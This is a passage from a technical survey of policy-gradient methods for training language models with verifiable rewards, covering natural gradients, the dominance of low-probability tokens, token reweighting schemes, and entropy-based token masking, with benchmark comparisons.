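Kakade (2001), in *A Natural Policy Gradient*, offers a more general way to remove the factor p(1−p). The ordinary gradient is the steepest direction when we measure distance in the parameters. The natural gradient instead measures distance by how much the policy's probabilities change. The two distances differ because the same change in a logit can change the probabilities by different amounts. Raising z from 0 to 1 moves p from 0.5 to 0.73, but raising it from −4.6 to −3.6 moves p only from 0.01 to 0.027.

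For small steps, that distance depends on the Fisher information, which is the average squared score. With one logit it is

p(1−p)² + (1−p)p² = p(1−p)

The natural gradient is the ordinary gradient divided by this quantity:

p(1−p)Δ / p(1−p) = Δ

Under this rule, the expected update equals the replacement effect. For the earlier choices A, B and C it is 1, 0.05 and 0, so A, the confident, decisive choice, gets twenty times as much credit as B, the uncertain choice with a small effect. The logit z rises at a constant rate and must increase by 4.6 to move p from 0.01 to 0.5, so recovery takes about 4.6/Δ.

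With many parameters, the Fisher information is a matrix, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the general rule, which multiplies the gradient by its inverse. If each action has its own logit, each logit then changes by the action's advantage. In the three-action example, the best action's logit therefore increases the most from the start, and the trap no longer occurs.

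The following table compares recovery times to p = 0.5, assuming exact gradients, when X always succeeds and Y always fails. GRPO removes part of the delay by dividing by the standard deviation of the reward, which is √(p(1−p)) here.

| Starting p | Ordinary gradient | Divided by standard deviation | Log of success rate | Natural gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13 | 5.3 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| 0.01 | 108 | 20 | 5.6 | 4.6 |
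| 0.001 | 1,013 | 63 | 7.9 | 6.9 |

### What happens when Δ has to be estimated

In practice Δ is unknown, and a saturated policy provides little evidence about it. Suppose Y has a probability of 0.99 and succeeds half the time, while X would succeed 60% of the time. X appears once on average in a batch of 100 samples, and 37% of batches don't include it at all. A single appearance gives an estimated success rate for X of either 0 or 1. Reducing the standard error of the estimated Δ to 0.1, the size of Δ itself, takes about 25 draws of X and so about 2,500 samples. If X and Y were equally likely, 100 samples would be enough.

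Dividing by p(1−p), like applying any fixed weight, enlarges the noise as much as the expected update, so it adds no evidence. At p = 0.01, it enlarges both by a factor of 101. With a baseline of 0.5 and a learning rate of 1, a success after X raises z by about 0.5 under the ordinary rule and by about 50 under the natural one. Even at a learning rate of 0.1, one lucky success under the natural rule would raise p from 0.01 to about 0.6. One unlucky failure would lower it to about 0.00007, and X would then appear about once in 15,000 samples.

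The ordinary gradient's slow response is therefore useful. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) defines an algorithm's committal rate as how fast an action's probability approaches 1 if the policy samples only that action. The paper proves that an algorithm that learns from its own samples can reach the best policy with certainty only if its committal rate for inferior actions is low.

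The two-option example shows why. Suppose there is no baseline and Y always earns a positive reward, so every draw of Y strengthens it. Under the ordinary gradient, the probability of X falls like 1/t. The sum of 1/t grows without limit, so the policy is certain to draw X again eventually. Under the natural gradient, the probability of X falls exponentially, so the sum is finite and the policy may never draw X again.

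*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that the Fisher matrix of a large network is usually impractical to compute, store and invert. For a model with a billion weights, the matrix would have a billion billion entries. Some algorithms approximate the natural gradient without building the matrix.

### Why Adam is not a substitute

Most developers train language models with Adam, an optimiser that also rescales gradients. For each weight, it divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. In the one-logit example with exact gradients, this would almost solve the problem, because dividing a small, steady gradient by its own size gives about 1.

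But a language model has no weight that affects only one choice. Each weight's gradient is the sum of contributions from all the tokens in a batch, and Adam rescales only that sum. If a saturated token contributes 0.001 to a weight's gradient and an uncertain token contributes 0.1, Adam divides both by the same number, so the ratio stays at 1 to 100. Razin and colleagues make this argument about whole prompts, and they used Adam in the experiments where learning stalled.

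The larger share of an update can also go to the prompts with the least left to gain. Suppose success on one prompt depends on a choice with p = 0.01 and success on another on a choice with p = 0.9, with Δ = 1 for both. Their expected gradients are 0.0099 and 0.09, so the second prompt gets about nine times as much of the update, although it has only 0.1 left to gain and the first has 0.99. Osband points out that this misallocation persists even with infinite samples. Raising the learning rate does not change the ratio either. Razin and colleagues raised it tenfold, a hundredfold and a thousandfold on NarrativeQA, and each time the training reward fell from 0.10 to about 0.05 or less.

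## When unlikely tokens dominate the update

All the tokens in a training batch change the same weights, so an update from one token also changes the probabilities of others. A token to which the model gave high probability produces a small update, which the larger updates from unlikely tokens elsewhere in the batch may outweigh. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) measured how much this happens in GRPO training in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*.

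### A limit on gradient size at every layer

If the sampled token has probability p, the length of its score at the logits lies between two multiples of 1 − p. The length is smallest when the other tokens share the remaining probability equally, and largest, at √2 × (1 − p), when one other token holds all of it.

Yang and colleagues carry these limits back through the network. Each layer has a Jacobian, a matrix that describes how a small change in the layer's input changes its output. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients, starts at the logits and multiplies by the transpose of one Jacobian after another. The paper assumes that the singular values of layer j's Jacobian, which measure how much it stretches vectors in different directions, lie between two positive constants, c_j and d_j. The gradient of the training objective with respect to a layer's output then satisfies

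C × |w| × √(N/(N−1)) × (1 − p) ≤ length ≤ D × |w| × √2 × (1 − p)

Here w is the token's weight in the objective, usually close to its advantage, and N is the size of the vocabulary. C is the product of the c_j for all later layers, and D is the product of the d_j.

If the other factors are similar for all tokens, a token with probability 0.1 has about nine times the gradient of a token with probability 0.9. But the two limits can be far apart. For example, if each of 28 layers scales vectors by a factor between 0.9 and 1.1, D is about 275 times C.

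The proof of the lower limit also has a gap. A language model's last layer turns a few thousand numbers into more than 100,000 logits, so the transpose of its Jacobian must map some nonzero gradients to zero. For example, suppose two tokens have identical output weights and a probability of 0.5 each. The score of either one has a length of 0.71 at the logits, but the gradient passed to the layers below is zero. The upper limit does not have this problem, and the experiments support the claim that gradient size is roughly proportional to 1 − p.

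### One update, split by probability

Yang and colleagues ran their experiments with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M on Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which the solver uses people's statements to work out whether each person is a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. They sorted the tokens in the model's responses into four equal ranges of probability. They then applied single updates with plain gradient descent instead of Adam and averaged the results over ten batches. The size of a token's gradient over all the model's parameters was roughly proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability.

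One update used only tokens with probabilities below 0.25, and another used only tokens with probabilities above 0.75. The update from unlikely tokens changed probabilities across the batch in almost the same pattern as the full update, while the update from likely tokens produced a very different pattern. The likely tokens' own probabilities changed more under the update from unlikely tokens than under the update from likely tokens.

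For a small step, an update from token i changes the log-probability of token j by the learning rate times i's advantage times the dot product of the two tokens' gradients. Suppose gradient lengths are proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. A token at 0.9 then changes its own log-probability in proportion to 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01. A token at 0.1 changes the likely token's log-probability in proportion to 0.9 × 0.1 × s, where s is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. With equal advantages, the unlikely token has the greater effect on the likely one whenever s is above about 0.11. If the likely token is at 0.99 and the unlikely one is still at 0.1, s only has to exceed about 0.011.

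Unlikely tokens can dominate the update even though they are rare. Across 100 positions like A in the earlier example, where the policy gives one option a probability of 0.99, on average 99 draws have scores of length 0.01 and one has a score of length 0.99. The lengths therefore add up to 0.99 for both the likely draws and the unlikely one. But if the gradients at different positions point in unrelated directions, they partly cancel, and their combined length is the square root of the sum of their squared lengths. That is about 0.1 for the 99 likely draws together and 0.99 for the unlikely one.

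### Movement against the advantage

Yang and colleagues then counted how often a token with a positive advantage gained probability after an update. Tokens that started out more likely gained probability less often, and those that started above 0.75 did so slightly less than half the time. This is about what we would expect if a likely token's own gradient hardly mattered and spillover from other tokens determined whether its probability rose or fell.

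The paper treats every such fall in probability as a wrong update, but a broadcast advantage is positive for every token in a correct response, including filler and mistakes, and some of those tokens should not become more likely. *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (2026) reports a similar pattern. The probabilities of nearly half of all tokens moved against the sign of their response's advantage, in both successful and failed responses. In both kinds of response, tokens that gained probability also had higher values, estimated by sampling continuations, than tokens that lost it.

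Some of the movement that Yang and colleagues count as error may be the cancellation that lets a shared advantage separate useful tokens from useless ones. Their test cannot distinguish this cancellation from harmful spillover, because it doesn't measure how each token affects success.

### Two remedies for the imbalance

Yang and colleagues propose two changes to GRPO. The simpler one, Advantage Reweighting, multiplies each token's advantage by

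αp + (1 − α)

With α = 0.3, the setting used for the puzzles, the weight rises from 0.7 for a token with almost no probability to 1 for a token that is almost certain. This correction is mild, since the gradient of a token with probability 0.1 is still almost seven times that of a token with probability 0.9, compared with nine times without the weight.

The method also reduces expected credit more at A, the confident choice, than at B, where both options have a probability of 0.5. A's expected credit falls by 29%, from 0.0099 to 0.0070, because nearly all of it comes from the rare draw of the wrong option, and the method reduces the weight of that draw to 0.70. B's falls by only 15%, from 0.0125 to 0.0106. If the method helps, it is probably because it reduces noise and spillover, which is consistent with the much smaller gradients that Yang and colleagues report during training.

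The other method is Low-Probability Token Isolation, or Lopti. It splits the tokens at a probability of 0.5, updates the model on the unlikely ones, and then updates it on the likely ones from the same responses. If the first update lowers the probability of a likely token with a positive advantage, that token's score grows and it counts for more in the second update. If the first update raises the token's probability, its score shrinks and it counts for less.

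Lopti's gains depend on updating the unlikely tokens first. When Yang and colleagues updated the likely tokens first, the results were much worse than with ordinary GRPO, and training collapsed after the fourth pass through the data. Both orders used the same number of updates, so the extra updates alone cannot explain the gains, though they do make Lopti require more computation than GRPO.

On the puzzles, starting from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Advantage Reweighting improved on GRPO's performance by a relative 35.9%, Lopti by 38.5%, and the two together by 46.2%. The differences were larger on puzzles with more inhabitants and became clearest late in training.

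The gains in mathematics were much smaller. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on two sets of problems and averaged its scores on five benchmarks.

| Training set | GRPO | With Advantage Reweighting | With Lopti |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 problems | 38.98% | 40.01% | 39.59% |
| 57,000 problems | 39.83% | 41.09% | 40.66% |

Combining the methods brought no further gain. All the experiments used the same random seed, so a difference of one point could be luck. But in *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens*, Lou, Xu and colleagues (2026) later ran Advantage Reweighting three times on each of three models and found average gains over GRPO of 1.0, 1.1 and 0.2 points. So the effect in mathematics is probably real on some models, but small.

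*On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) recommends the opposite correction. The paper finds that the tokens whose log-probability rises most during training tend to be unlikely ones, and it gives such tokens more weight. This improved accuracy on every model and dataset in the study and outperformed Advantage Reweighting overall. If both corrections can beat the same baseline, a gain from either is weak evidence that the original update gave the wrong tokens too much weight.

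Some of the disagreement may come from clipping. The ratio of new to old probability varies most for unlikely tokens, so clipping removes more of them. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) reports that in GRPO training of Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, unlikely tokens had much larger gradients while the current policy was close to the one that generated the responses. Likely tokens dominated once the two policies had moved further apart. Yang and colleagues' finding therefore describes training on fresh responses and may not hold when a batch is reused many times.

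### Training without the likely tokens

Small gradients might suggest that training could simply ignore likely tokens. Yang and colleagues tested this on the puzzles by masking the likely tokens, so that only unlikely ones contributed to the update, and the model did much worse than with ordinary GRPO. (This mask depends on the probability of the drawn token, so it is not the same as selecting positions by entropy.)

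The two-option calculation does not predict this harm, because the likely draws at A supply only 1% of the expected credit and masking them should have almost no effect. Spillover is a better explanation. When updates from other tokens lower a likely token's probability, the token's own gradient normally helps restore it and grows as the probability falls. Masking removes this correction. Lopti's failure in reverse order also fits this explanation, which Yang and colleagues did not test directly.

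The result shows that likely tokens matter to training as a group, but not which of them contribute to success, since a model could need the gradients of routine words just to keep writing them correctly.

### More credit for confident successes, less for unlikely ones

Fang and colleagues call their extra weight for confident tokens gradient compensation. It multiplies a positive advantage by

1 + k × (H_max − H) / (H_max − H_min)

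where H is the token entropy at that position, H_max and H_min are the highest and lowest values in the batch, and k sets the largest possible increase. A token at the most confident position gets a weight of 1 + k, and a token at the most uncertain one gets a weight of 1.

On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the average score over six benchmarks was 37.2% with GRPO and 41.6% with the complete method, which combines compensation with two other parts. Compensation alone averaged 37.6% and did worse than GRPO on two of the six benchmarks. Adding it to one or both of the other parts gained 1.0 to 1.7 points. So compensation seems to help, but mainly in combination with the other parts, and most of the improvement came from them.

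*ReCo* (2026) again does the reverse, making updates smaller at saturated choices and relatively larger where other tokens remain plausible. This is meant to stop the policy from concentrating on a few responses, and the extra credit in gradient compensation would work against that.

Lou and colleagues focus on a different group of tokens, the very unlikely ones in correct responses. A model can make an error, recover and still reach the right answer, and the broadcast advantage then makes the error more likely too. They had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 mark local errors in correct responses that Qwen3-1.7B-Base produced during the first 50 GRPO updates. The marked passages in the responses they analysed contained between 1,942 and 3,119 tokens, depending on the point in training.

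Their correction, Tail-Aware Credit Calibration (TACO), compares a token's probability with the uncertainty at its position. With the default settings, the formula reduces to a simple rule. A token in a successful response loses credit if its probability is below

L = 0.01 × e^(−H)

and its weight is then 1 − 0.9 × (1 − p/L). The advantages of failed responses do not change.

Two earlier examples show how entropy affects credit. When one token has a probability of 0.6 and forty others have 0.01 each, L is about 0.0012, so all the tokens keep their full credit. When one token has a probability of 0.99 and ten others have 0.001 each, L is about 0.0092, and each of the ten keeps only about a fifth of its credit. An unlikely token therefore loses credit only when the model was confident in another token.

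TACO raised average scores over GRPO by between 2.2 and 3.2 points on four models, with three runs each. Lou and colleagues also tested simpler versions on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, where GRPO averaged 28.6%:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| TACO | 31.7% |
| Selection by probability alone | 29.8% |
| Same selection as TACO, with credit cut to zero | 29.1% |
| Selection by entropy alone | 28.5% |
| Random selection | 27.0% |

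Random selection reduced credit for the same number of tokens as TACO, and by the same amount, so the gain depends on which tokens TACO selects. Cutting the selected tokens' credit to zero lost most of the gain, which suggests that some of them were useful. *Which Tokens Matter?* (2026) also combines probability with entropy, but it removes very predictable tokens as well as very surprising ones. It too reports better results than its baselines.

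### Too much credit for what already works

In *Delightful Policy Gradient*, Osband argues that the expected gradient gives too much weight to contexts (single decision problems, such as one prompt or one image) that the policy already handles well. This seems to contradict the complaint about confident tokens. His example is a classifier that he says allocates more gradient to an image it gets right 99% of the time than to one it gets right 50% of the time.

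This claim is wrong for the two-option choice if "more gradient" means a longer vector. Suppose the policy picks the right option with probability p and the wrong one otherwise. The table compares the expected policy gradient with the gradient of supervised learning, which uses the right answer as a label and raises its log-probability directly.

| p | Policy gradient, p(1−p) | Supervised gradient, 1−p |
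|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.99 |

Osband writes the expected policy gradient for each context as p, the probability of the right answer, times the score of that answer. His claim compares only the weights p, and his analysis of several contexts treats the lengths of the scores as fixed. But the score shrinks as p rises, and the full gradient is 25 times smaller at p = 0.99 than at p = 0.5.

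The claim is correct as a comparison with supervised learning. The policy gradient is 99% of the supervised gradient when the correct token has probability 0.99, and 1% when it has probability 0.01. Relative to the failures that remain, the policy gradient therefore favours contexts that the policy already handles well. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) uses the same factor, p, to argue that REINFORCE updates likely tokens more strongly than unlikely ones. This doesn't contradict Yang and colleagues, because they measured the gradient of a token once the model had drawn it, which is proportional to 1 − p. The expected gradient also depends on how often the model draws the token, so it is proportional to p(1 − p).

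So a confident success can get little credit relative to how much depends on it, yet too much relative to how much remains to learn. These claims are compatible, but the remedies conflict, because gradient compensation strengthens the updates from confident successes and Osband's method shifts weight away from them.

As a formula, the factor by which his method multiplies each update is

1 / (1 + e^(−advantage × surprisal))

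where surprisal is −ln p. This gate is about 0.5 for an action the policy expects, near 1 for an unlikely action that succeeds, and near 0 for an unlikely action that fails. Osband's reasoning is that the policy already avoids the unlikely failure, so there is little to gain from pushing it down further.

At A, the ordinary expected gradient is 0.0099 whether the confident choice is right or wrong. With the gate, it is about 0.00015 when the choice is right and 0.0097 when it is wrong, so the confident mistake gets about 65 times as much credit. But the gated gradient matches causal contribution even less closely than the ordinary one, since the option that decides every success now gets almost no credit for it.

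Osband tested the method on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. The learner guessed each digit and was told only whether it was right. The gate closed about half the gap between the ordinary policy gradient and supervised learning. It still had an advantage with 100 guesses per image, so reduced noise cannot explain all of the improvement. A small Transformer, the type of network used in language models, also made fewer errors when trained with the method to reverse a sequence of symbols than when trained with REINFORCE or PPO, and the advantage grew with the length of the sequence.

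These tests are very different from training a large language model, and Osband leaves open whether the results carry over. He calls the rule "deliberately biased" in a follow-up paper, *Delightful Policy Gradient under Distributed Friction* (2026), because it does not estimate the gradient of expected reward. The rule also depends on the scale of the advantages, which he recommends keeping around 1. Under GRPO, a single success among eight responses has an advantage of 2.65, which would make the gate considerably sharper.

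### The unlikely token in a successful response

The methods differ most when the model samples an unlikely token at a position where it is confident. The next table uses the position where one token has probability 0.99 and ten have probability 0.001 each, and assumes an advantage of +1 for a success and −1 for a failure. Each entry is the weight by which a method multiplies the ordinary update.

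| Method | Likely token, success | Unlikely token, success | Unlikely token, failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage Reweighting (α = 0.3) | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Gradient compensation | about 1 + k | about 1 + k | 1 |
| TACO | 1 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Delightful Policy Gradient | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.001 |

In a successful response, TACO cuts the unlikely token's credit to a fifth of the likely token's, while Osband's gate raises it to twice the likely token's. Each is reasonable under a different assumption about how the token contributed to the success. In the digit task, the guess alone determines the reward, so an unlikely guess that succeeds is a real discovery, and a policy that is confidently wrong has little else to learn from.

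In a long response with one reward at the end, an unlikely token may have had nothing to do with the success. Lou and colleagues show a correct geometry solution by Qwen3-4B-Base that begins with a broken table, stray Korean text and the word "Daisy" before the model restates the problem and solves it. Osband's gate would give those stray tokens about twice the weight of the routine steps that produced the answer. TACO would suppress them, but it would also suppress an equally unlikely token that had corrected a confident mistake. The two tokens would have the same probability, entropy and advantage, so they could be distinguished only by their replacement effects.

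## Training on only the most uncertain fifth of tokens

Advantage Reweighting, TACO and similar corrections change how much each token counts but keep most tokens in the update, while a mask drops the gradients of some tokens altogether. In June 2025, Wang and colleagues used a mask to train on only the fifth of tokens at the most uncertain positions, and their larger models solved more problems than with ordinary training. They concluded that these tokens drive nearly all of the improvement from RLVR because they decide the direction of the reasoning. They have fairly strong evidence about the updates but much weaker evidence that these tokens decide the reasoning.

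### Where the uncertainty lies

Wang and colleagues collected the Qwen3-8B entropies mentioned earlier from the model's solutions to the 60 problems in the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examinations (AIME). Half of the positions had an entropy below 0.01, and only a fifth had an entropy above 0.672.

That boundary is high for a choice between two options, whose entropy cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.693. A two-way choice passes 0.672 only if both options have probabilities between about 0.4 and 0.6. In the earlier example, B and C pass, but A does not, because its entropy is 0.056. A 70/30 choice has an entropy of 0.611 and also falls below the boundary, although its factor p(1−p) is 0.21, close to the maximum of 0.25. So the lower four fifths contain many saturated choices and some real decisions.

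Among common tokens, words such as "wait", "however", "thus" and "suppose" had the highest average entropy, while word endings, fragments of code and parts of formulas made up most of the lowest. Wang and colleagues call the high-entropy tokens forks because they often begin a new turn in the reasoning. But a model can also split its probability between "thus" and "so" when either leads to the same answer, which would make the position like C.

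To check the role of the forks, they varied the temperature, a number that divides the logits before the softmax. A temperature below 1 concentrates the probability on the most likely tokens, and one above 1 spreads it out. They set one temperature for positions above the 0.672 boundary and another for the rest, then measured accuracy on AIME. Lowering the temperature hurt accuracy much more at the uncertain positions than elsewhere. Raising it hurt accuracy much more at the other positions, where it could make the model write nonsense.

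The paper presents both results as evidence that forks are important, but the softmax explains much of the first result. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.99 and ten others have 0.001 each. Halving the temperature raises the likely token only to 0.99999, so the model behaves almost as before. If one token has 0.6 and forty others have 0.01 each, the same change raises the likely token to 0.99. Lowering the temperature is therefore a weak test of whether confident positions matter.

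Raising the temperature does test the tokens the model writes with confidence. Doubling it lowers the token's probability from 0.99 to 0.76, so the model writes something unlikely at about one in four such positions. This replacement test is crude because it changes many positions at once, but the nonsense that followed suggests that answers depend heavily on the confident tokens.

### The same positions before and after training

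Wang and colleagues also tested whether training changes which positions are uncertain. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base with DAPO for 1,360 steps, then used earlier checkpoints to compute the entropy at each position in the final model's responses. The base model's most uncertain fifth of positions included 86.67% of the final model's, compared with the 20% expected by chance. Entropy changed most at positions that were uncertain from the start and changed little elsewhere.

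A high overlap is compatible with large changes in behaviour at the same positions, because entropy measures how undecided a policy is, not which option it prefers. If training moves the probability of one of two options from 0.3 to 0.7, the entropy is 0.611 nats both before and after, although the model now usually picks the other option.

*Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange* (2025) reports a similar concentration in probability changes. Once the gains from training had levelled off, more than 99% of tokens changed in probability by less than 0.06 after updates, and the larger changes were mainly at high-entropy positions. But probabilities near 0 or 1 change little when the logits change, so the probabilities at confident positions would change little whether or not success depended on those positions.

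### The mask and its gains

The mask adds one factor to the usual update, so that each token contributes

m × advantage × score

where m is 1 if the entropy at the token's position reaches a threshold and 0 if it does not. The threshold is set within each batch so that a fifth of all tokens pass. Nothing else in DAPO changes.

Wang and colleagues compared training on only the most uncertain fifth of tokens with ordinary DAPO on three base models, using about 17,000 mathematics problems. They tested each model on six sets of problems, with 16 responses per problem.

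| Model | Average, all tokens | Average, top fifth | Average gain | AIME 2024 gain | AIME 2025 gain | Change in response length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B-Base | 66.59% | 70.69% | 4.10 | 7.71 | 11.04 | +24% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 61.40% | 64.39% | 2.99 | 5.21 | 4.79 | +61% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.71% | 54.23% | 0.53 | 1.25 | 0.83 | +37% |

The two AIME sets account for about three quarters of the average gain at 32B. Each set has 30 problems, so a gain of 11.04 points is a little more than three problems. On the other four sets, the 32B model gained 1.5 points on average and the 14B model gained 2.0. The paper describes a scaling trend, but the trend is based on one model of each size, and the paper reports no variation across repeated training runs.

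On the 8B model, training on the most uncertain 10%, 20% or 50% of tokens led to similar accuracy. On the two larger models, 10% was slightly worse than 20%, and using all tokens was clearly worse. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the 32B model also did better when trained on the top 10% or 20% than on all tokens, although its training problems were mainly mathematical.

Wang and colleagues also trained the 8B model on only the least uncertain 80% of tokens. Its accuracy fell well below that of ordinary DAPO, although this run used four times as many tokens as the run on the most uncertain fifth.

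A fifth of the tokens can be enough partly because they supply most of the update anyway. *CreditFilter* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measured the fork probability, which equals the average squared length of the score at the logits, throughout responses from Qwen3-8B-Base. Its figures imply that the most uncertain fifth of each response accounts for about 75% of the total squared length in correct responses and about 59% in wrong ones.

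If the mask works because it selects large gradients, selecting tokens by gradient size should work at least as well. Lv, Zhang and Zhang (2026) tested this in *GMTS*. They found that gradient length rises almost in proportion to entropy within a response, but not across responses, because advantages differ. So they ranked tokens by entropy times the absolute value of the advantage, and gave tokens removed by clipping a score of zero. In a group with two correct responses out of eight, the advantages are +1.73 for correct responses and −0.58 for incorrect ones, so a token in a correct response needs only a third of the entropy to rank equally with a token in an incorrect one. Keeping the top fifth by this measure beat the entropy mask by about 1 to 3 points on mathematics. This supports using gradient size to choose tokens for training, although they did not measure how replacing or removing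 those tokens would change the answers.

### What a masking experiment can show

In these models, updating on only the most uncertain fifth of tokens was enough to produce the gains of RLVR. The other tokens can still affect the answers, since the masked run sampled all of them and the reward depended on them. For example, a model that always converts miles to kilometres correctly needs no update at that step, but its solution would fail without the conversion. The masking experiment compares two training procedures, so it does not measure replacement and removal effects, which come from comparing two versions of a response.

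Training also changes the probabilities of the masked tokens, because the model uses the same weights to predict every token. *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* finds that an update at one occurrence of a token can also change the probability of its other occurrences, mostly where the model is unsure of both. Some of the improvement from masked training may therefore come from changes at the masked tokens.

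A further difficulty is that a random fifth of tokens may also be enough. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, trained Qwen3-8B-Base with DAPO on 20% of tokens chosen at random. Over repeated runs, the model averaged 33.7% on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 34.4% when trained on all tokens. In another comparison, with different data and a different number of steps, it scored 42.6% with the random fifth and 43.6% with all tokens.

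*Not all tokens are needed (NAT)* (2026) explains why this can work. If a random mask keeps each token with probability 0.2 and multiplies each kept token's contribution by 5, the average update equals the full GRPO update. Individual updates are noisier, but they do not favour any type of token. The mask saves computation in backpropagation but little in the forward pass, because the model must still process earlier tokens to compute the probability of a later one.

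The success of training on a random fifth of tokens shows that a fifth is enough partly because tokens are redundant. It does not show that uncertain tokens are unimportant, since a random fifth contains, on average, a fifth of them. The run on the least uncertain 80% of tokens is better evidence that the uncertain tokens are special, because it excluded all of them and did much worse.

Even that run's result could mean either that the model lacked useful updates from uncertain tokens or that the remaining updates did harm by making confident choices more confident. Overall entropy did fall sharply in that run. When Zhao and colleagues gave the most confident tokens in each response the largest weights, entropy also collapsed, to 0.01, and scores on three tests were 6 to 14 points below DAPO's.

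In theory, uncertain positions can receive more credit than confident ones, but they may receive none. Once we know that a response succeeded, we can revise our estimate of which token the model wrote at each position. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) uses the fact that entropy limits the average size of this revision. Only uncertain positions can have a large average revision, so the paper describes the most uncertain fifth of tokens as candidates for credit. The limit is high for C, but its expected credit is zero.

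### Longer responses, higher entropy and other models

The masked models wrote longer responses at every size, and length may account for some of the gain. When Wang and colleagues raised the limit from 20,480 to 29,696 tokens and continued training the masked 32B model, its score on AIME 2024 rose from 63.5% to 68.1%, though the extra training may also have contributed. But larger increases in length did not always come with larger gains. The 14B model's responses lengthened most, while the 32B model's score improved most. The 8B model's responses were 37% longer, but its score was half a point higher.

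Wang and colleagues favour exploration as the explanation. Training on the top 20% of tokens kept overall entropy higher than training on 10%, 50% or all of them, so the model continued to try different approaches. If exploration is the reason, the mask might help by not reinforcing confident tokens, even if many of the tokens it keeps don't affect the answer. On the 8B model, however, entropy differed between fractions but accuracy hardly did. Wang and colleagues suggest that a smaller model has too little capacity to benefit from exploration, which is plausible but would need a separate test.

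Evidence from outside the Qwen family is weak. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B began with about 1% accuracy on the training problems and often repeated words when Wang and colleagues applied DAPO directly. So they first trained it on 10,000 correct solutions written by Qwen3-32B, then used the remaining 7,398 problems for reinforcement learning. The masked version stayed ahead of ordinary DAPO and wrote longer responses, but both scored so low on AIME 2024 that Wang and colleagues call the result less convincing. The initial training also taught Llama to imitate a Qwen model, so the test was not fully independent of that family.

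### Re-tests on Qwen3-8B-Base

Zhao and colleagues tested the mask again on the smallest of the three Qwen models. They trained for 400 steps, with 128 problems per step and 16 responses to each, and sampled 32 responses per test problem. One run used the script that Wang's team had released. Two others used the fixed settings of Zhao's own DAPO run with the same top-fifth rule added, one ranking tokens across the whole batch and the other ranking them within each response.

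The scores below are averages over three checkpoints near the end of training. The last two columns describe the final checkpoint. A response counts as unanswered if it reached the 20,480-token limit without giving an answer.

| Run | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Tokens per response, AIME 2024 | Unanswered, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO, all tokens | 83.0% | 24.4% | 17.7% | 5,361 | 4.6% |
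| Mask, released script | 82.7% | 30.2% | 23.6% | 8,866 | 10.9% |
| Mask, ranked across the batch | 74.1% | 19.3% | 14.9% | 3,961 | 6.6% |
| Mask, ranked within each response | 82.5% | 32.2% | 26.3% | 10,972 | 25.5% |

The released script raised scores by about 6 points on each AIME set and made no difference on MATH500, a set of 500 generally easier problems. With fixed DAPO settings, the batch-wide rule scored below DAPO on all three tests. Ranking tokens within each response raised AIME scores by about 8 points and again left MATH500 scores almost unchanged.

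The script also ranks tokens across responses, so the gap of 9 to 11 points between it and the batch-wide run must come from something else. It ranks tokens from 32 responses at a time by their entropy under the current policy, while the batch-wide run ranks tokens from the whole batch by their entropy before the update. The script also has a warm-up period, stronger weight decay, a different clipping constant and a grader that accepts equivalent forms of an answer. Any of these differences, or chance, could explain the gap.

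Each of these results comes from one run, so chance is a serious possibility. When Zhao and colleagues repeated ordinary DAPO with the training problems in three different orders, scores ranged from 66.0% to 85.8% on MATH500, from 16.3% to 25.6% on AIME 2024, and from 13.1% to 19.2% on AIME 2025. The batch-wide mask's scores fall within all three ranges, so its apparent harm may be luck. The other two masks beat every DAPO run on both AIME sets, so their gains are less likely to be luck.

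Repeated runs also provide some evidence for ranking tokens within each response. Three runs that used this rule also made smaller positive updates on problems the model mostly solves and returned to equal weights when entropy was high. All three beat every DAPO run on both AIME sets. Their MATH500 scores ranged from 72.2% to 87.7%, so the advantage did not extend to that test.

Wang's team trained ordinary DAPO on the same model with 512 problems per step and reported scores from the best checkpoint of 89.2% on MATH500, 33.3% on AIME 2024 and 25.4% on AIME 2025. The later study's baseline, run with the released script, stayed below all three figures. The larger gain in that study may therefore reflect a weaker baseline as much as a better mask.

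In the study that tested random fifths, Li and colleagues found a different pattern on the same base model. Training only on tokens with high next-token entropy gave the same average score as training on all tokens, 34.4%. But the AIME score fell from 5.8% to 1.8%, while the score on MATH, a broader set of problems, rose from 71.8% to 74.4%. Their training problems, number of responses per problem and scoring rules all differed from Zhao's, so the conflict is hard to interpret. Still, it shows that the mask does not reliably raise AIME scores, even for one base model.

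#### Why the ranking matters

A single entropy threshold for the whole batch treats correct and wrong responses differently. The base model's wrong responses were more uncertain throughout. When tokens were ranked from most to least uncertain, average entropy was about 1.05 near the cutoff for the top eighth of a correct response and the top quarter of a wrong one. A threshold of 1.05 would therefore keep about twice as large a share of the wrong response, and longer wrong responses would gain even more weight.

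Ranking tokens within each response removes this imbalance because every response keeps a fifth of its tokens. Zhao and colleagues say they prefer it for this reason. *EARL* (2025), a method for training models to write code for chip design, had already used a cutoff within each response because typical entropy differs between prompts.

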